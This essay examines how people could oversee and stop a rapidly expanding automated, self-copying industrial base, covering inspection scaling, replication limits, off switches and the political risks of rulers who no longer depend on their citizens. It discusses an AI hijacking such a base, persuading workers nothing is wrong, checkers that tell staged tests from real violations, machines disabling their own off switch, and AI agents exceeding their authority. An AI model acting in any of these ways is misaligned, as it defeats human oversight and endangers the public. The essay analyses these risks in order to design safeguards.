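Suppose a base starts with 1,000 plants and enough human inspectors to visit each one once a year. After one doubling, the same inspectors could visit only half of the plants in a year, and after ten doublings about one in a thousand. Half of the plants would be less than one doubling time old, so most would never have been inspected.

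Hiring more inspectors would work for a while. A staff of 500 would have to grow to 512,000 over ten doublings, which a large country could manage. After 18 doublings, the staff would have to number 131 million, about four-fifths of the American workforce.

Inspectors can find a common problem by checking a small random sample of plants. If 1% of plants break a rule, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are a few thousand plants or a million. Sampling works badly for rare violations. If a single plant in a million secretly makes weapons, inspectors who visit 1,000 plants a year have a 0.1% chance of finding it that year. An employee might report it first in an ordinary factory, but a fully automated plant has no workers to notice it.

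The checking therefore has to grow with the base, which means automating it. This need not cost much. If 1% of the machines did nothing but inspect the rest, growth would slow by about 1%, and a base that would have grown 1,024-fold in ten years would grow about 955-fold. But the number of mistakes would grow along with the base. The table assumes that one plant in 1,000 breaks a rule each year and that automated checks miss 1% of violations:

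| Doublings | Plants | Time between human visits | Violations that automated checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 year | One in 100 years |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 years | One in 12 years |
| 5 | 32,000 | 32 years | One in 3 years |
| 7 | 128,000 | 128 years | About one a year |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 1,024 years | Ten a year |

To keep the number of missed violations constant, the checkers would have to halve their error rate with every doubling, from 1% to about 0.001%. A second set of checkers would help if it made different mistakes. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of violations would together miss 0.01%, but if both ran on the same AI model and missed the same violations, they would still miss 1%.

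People would also have to decide whether to trust the checkers. They could stage violations and count how many the checkers reported. If the checkers reported all of 3,000 staged violations, people could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 0.1%. Confirming that they miss fewer than 0.001% would take about 300,000 staged violations. Even then, people would learn little from the test about a checker that could tell a staged violation from a real one.

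### Limits on copying

Designers could instead make the machines easier to stop. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, drew up guidelines for this in 1999 and 2000. They cover molecular machines, but most of the ideas would also work for factories. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, think that two of the methods, relying on imported parts and on central instructions, make copying outside a controlled setting almost impossible.

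Imported parts limit copying if the machines need them and cannot find or make them. The guidelines suggest a single artificial fuel, or artificial "vitamins" that do not exist in nature. *To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) applies the idea to the Moon. Earth would supply sodium and chlorine, which are scarce there, and a central site at the lunar south pole would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. People could prevent further copying from either Earth or the Moon by withholding that location's supply.

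Machines that get their instructions from a central broadcast can copy themselves only while they receive it. Freitas and Merkle add that replicators should generally be safer if their instructions are less abstract. An order to move an arm three centimetres leaves a machine less freedom than an order to build another factory, but giving such detailed orders requires the centre to work out and send every movement.

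Limiting how many times machines can copy themselves would let a base grow to a planned size and then stop. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, takes the idea from telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides until it can no longer divide. Each machine would have a row of blank memory cells and would physically remove one before each round of copying. If every machine made two copies per round, the population would triple each time and reach 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, after 13 rounds.

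The weakness is the additional counter needed to make two copies per round. Ellery warns that if it failed, the machines could multiply without limit, much like cancer cells. Reaching 1.6 million machines takes about 1.6 million copies, so if the counter failed once in a million copies, the chance of at least one failure would be 80%. A single machine without a limit could have 1.6 million descendants after another 13 rounds. Ellery would add a stored computer virus that disables a machine's control circuits if the machine starts a third copy in one round.

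Copying errors could also gradually change what the machines do. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a machine that skips its other tasks to make more copies of itself. Its descendants would do the same and might soon dominate the population, depending on how much faster they multiply. If their number doubled every year while the number of normal machines doubled every two years, the descendants of one such machine among a million would take 40 years to become as numerous as the normal machines. This kind of drift is therefore a bigger danger for a base left alone in space than for a ten-year expansion on Earth.

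Foresight's guidelines would encrypt each machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambled it completely. A machine with a defective blueprint could then build nothing, whereas without encryption it might build something slightly different. Ellery prefers error-correcting codes, which repair copying errors in the blueprint.

### Switching off a self-copying factory

NASA's lunar team proposed two ways to stop its factories. The instructions could include a cut-off after a set number of copies, or a signal from Earth could cut the main power to one factory, a group or all of them. Freitas and Gilbreath expect the power switch to be comparatively easy to build, because a factory gets its electricity from a central source, while every cell in an organism produces its own energy.

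In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, von Tiesenhausen (1982), a member of the team, has a central system give such orders. Each factory runs itself, but the central system counts the factories, ends expansion when they reach the planned capacity, distributes power and reprograms any factory with copying errors.

Small machines would be harder to stop. NASA's team thought that self-copying machines weighing between 100 kg and 10 tonnes might become almost physically impossible to control once there were enough of them. The Autofac, the proposed self-copying machine shop, would weigh only 50 kg. NASA's team suggested using "predator" machines to take the others apart. If each predator could dismantle one machine a day, two could contain a population of 1,000 that doubled every year. If nobody acted for ten years, containing the population would take nearly 2,000 predators.

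The team also asked how sophisticated a machine would have to be to find and disable its own off switch. It concluded that the machine would probably need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own parts. The team did not know whether these would be enough. A factory that repairs itself without people has to inspect and rebuild itself, and an AI system that could replace the factory's engineers could presumably form new concepts and write its own programs.

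People might also be unwilling to use the switch. Freitas and Gilbreath were already asking in 1982 whether society could unplug all its computers. If an automated base supplied a country's food and electricity, turning it off could do more harm than whatever had gone wrong. A switch that isolates a few factories would be more useful, because a government might be willing to use it.

### What the limits cost

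Most of these limits slow a base down or leave it dependent on someone else. The table applies them to a base that would otherwise double every year:

| Limit | Size after ten years, starting from 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | Hard to stop without force |
| Remote power switch, never used | 1,024 | An intruder could use it |
| Central instructions, unavailable a tenth of the time | 512 | Jamming, or theft of the transmitter's codes |
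| Inspection that delays every new plant by three months | About 390 | The number of inspectors has to grow with the base |
| Copying limited to five doublings | 32 | A faulty counter |
| Imported parts, enough each year for one more base of the original size | About 11 | The supplier may fail or make demands |

The power switch is the exception, since it doesn't slow growth until someone uses it. But it requires every factory to draw on a central supply, which rules out factories with their own generators. Encrypted blueprints also slow growth in a way that the table leaves out. If factories cannot change their own designs, every improvement has to come from the centre, so designs improve more slowly.

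An owner whose factories no longer needed imported parts would have about 90 times as much industry after ten years as one who kept to the fixed supply of those parts. Owners and competing states would therefore have a strong reason to remove the most restrictive limits, so a regulator could not rely on voluntary guidelines to keep the limits in place.

Limits on copying also do nothing about the misuse of existing machines. Foresight's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether machines could run out of control or fall into the wrong hands. An arms factory that cannot copy itself is still dangerous if someone hijacks it.

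### AI systems that still need people

The AI system that runs the industrial base could itself hijack it. AI systems now depend on people to generate their electricity, make their chips and repair their data centres. If an AI system acted against its owners, those people could stop work. An industrial base that could run without people would remove this safeguard, which is one reason faster industrial growth could bring an AI takeover sooner.

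The safeguard could last for some time after AI starts to manage industry, because people would still do the physical work and could refuse to do it. Forethought expects a first stage in which AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones and advising them. It guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold in this stage: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs.

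Workers' refusal would be effective only if enough of them acted together. Each worker might see only a small part of a project and not know what it was for. An AI system with money could also hire replacements, or persuade most people that nothing was wrong. Workers could therefore stop the machines only if someone found out what the machines were doing and told the rest.

AI systems could also keep running without people well before they had an industrial base that could expand without people. They would only need to replace what wore out. With a ten-year stock of spare chips, they could put off making new ones for that long, as long as the number of machines stayed the same. If people still made an essential 1% of the parts, they could halt growth quickly by withholding them, but it might take years for this to shut down the existing machines.

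Well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, could make supervision much better. It could read the records of a million plants every day and choose the few that most needed a human visit, which would catch rare violations that random sampling misses. It could also explain to a legislature what a proposed expansion would lead to. Such AI would solve much of the inspection problem, provided that people had good reason to trust it before depending on it.

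*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* agrees that AI advisers might help significantly, but expects human thinking and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck. It compares the situation to living through the technological changes of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also warns that some of the problems will arrive before there is AI that is both aligned and far more capable than people.

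If AI agents exceeded their authority in a software test, that would be a reason to be cautious about automated checkers, but it would not show that AI could run factories without people.

### Rulers who do not need their people

Even if the machines obeyed every order, citizens would have to worry about who gave the orders. Binder thinks automated states could become like oil states, whose rulers can ignore their people. He compares citizens to horses, which worked fields and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary.

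Research on oil states gives this claim some support. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic. He found evidence for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax less and spend more, which weakens the demand for representation. They can also pay for larger security forces. And oil wealth does not move people into the factory and office jobs where they might organise.

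Other researchers dispute the link. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. In many of their calculations, resource wealth was associated with more democracy. They argue that when researchers compare countries, they can mistake the effects of other lasting differences, such as older institutions, for effects of oil. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries, because it gives the rich less reason to fear that voters will tax them.

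In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s. During that decade, many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies, which had previously kept much of the profit. If that change explains the finding, the damage comes more from rulers controlling the revenue than from the oil itself. Together, the studies suggest that oil probably helps existing autocracies survive, but the evidence that it brings down established democracies is weaker.

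Automation could make rulers even less dependent on their people than oil does, because oil states still need workers and soldiers. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and the government fell the same day. A ruler with automated oilfields and automated security forces would not have faced either problem.

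The small Gulf monarchies may be a closer comparison. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work and have no vote. The rulers could manage without most of their citizens' labour, yet they give citizens public jobs, housing support and health care. These citizens live well but have little power to remove their governments. There are also few of them, so these benefits cost the rulers little.

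### Ownership, votes and shared output

If citizens owned the machines, a government would have to tax those citizens or take their property to raise revenue, so it would still depend on them. Public funds are one way to spread ownership. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a state fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Shares held in each citizen's own name might be harder to cut, but that protection would still depend on the government obeying the courts.

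Voting can also protect citizens whom the state does not need, as in oil-rich Norway, but it does not always do so. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, yet they have had an elected parliament for most of the period since 1963. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. An election result matters only if the people with weapons respect it, and automated forces would obey whoever held their codes.

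Designers could divide that power by requiring several institutions to approve central instructions, for example any three of the head of government, the two houses of the legislature, the supreme court and an elected auditor. No single person could then order the machines to expand or turn them on the public. This would slow decisions, and a deadlock could leave a country unable to respond to an attack. The arrangement would also fail if the AI systems that enforced it were not trustworthy.

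Sharing output widely would become much easier as the industrial base grew. If production rose 20-fold, a twentieth of it would equal everything the economy makes today. Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone in the world could live like a wealthy American. Rulers could therefore easily be generous, but people who depended on that generosity would have no way to compel it. This makes shared output a weaker protection than ownership or votes, though a secure income would make it easier for people to defend their ownership and votes.

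*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends creating institutions, before AI progress speeds up, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. It also recommends keeping the best AI available to many parties within each country. Citizens would have the most influence over these measures while industry still needed their work. During Forethought's first stage, a general strike could still stop the factories, so workers could demand shares in the machines and a say in who controls them before helping to build their own replacements.
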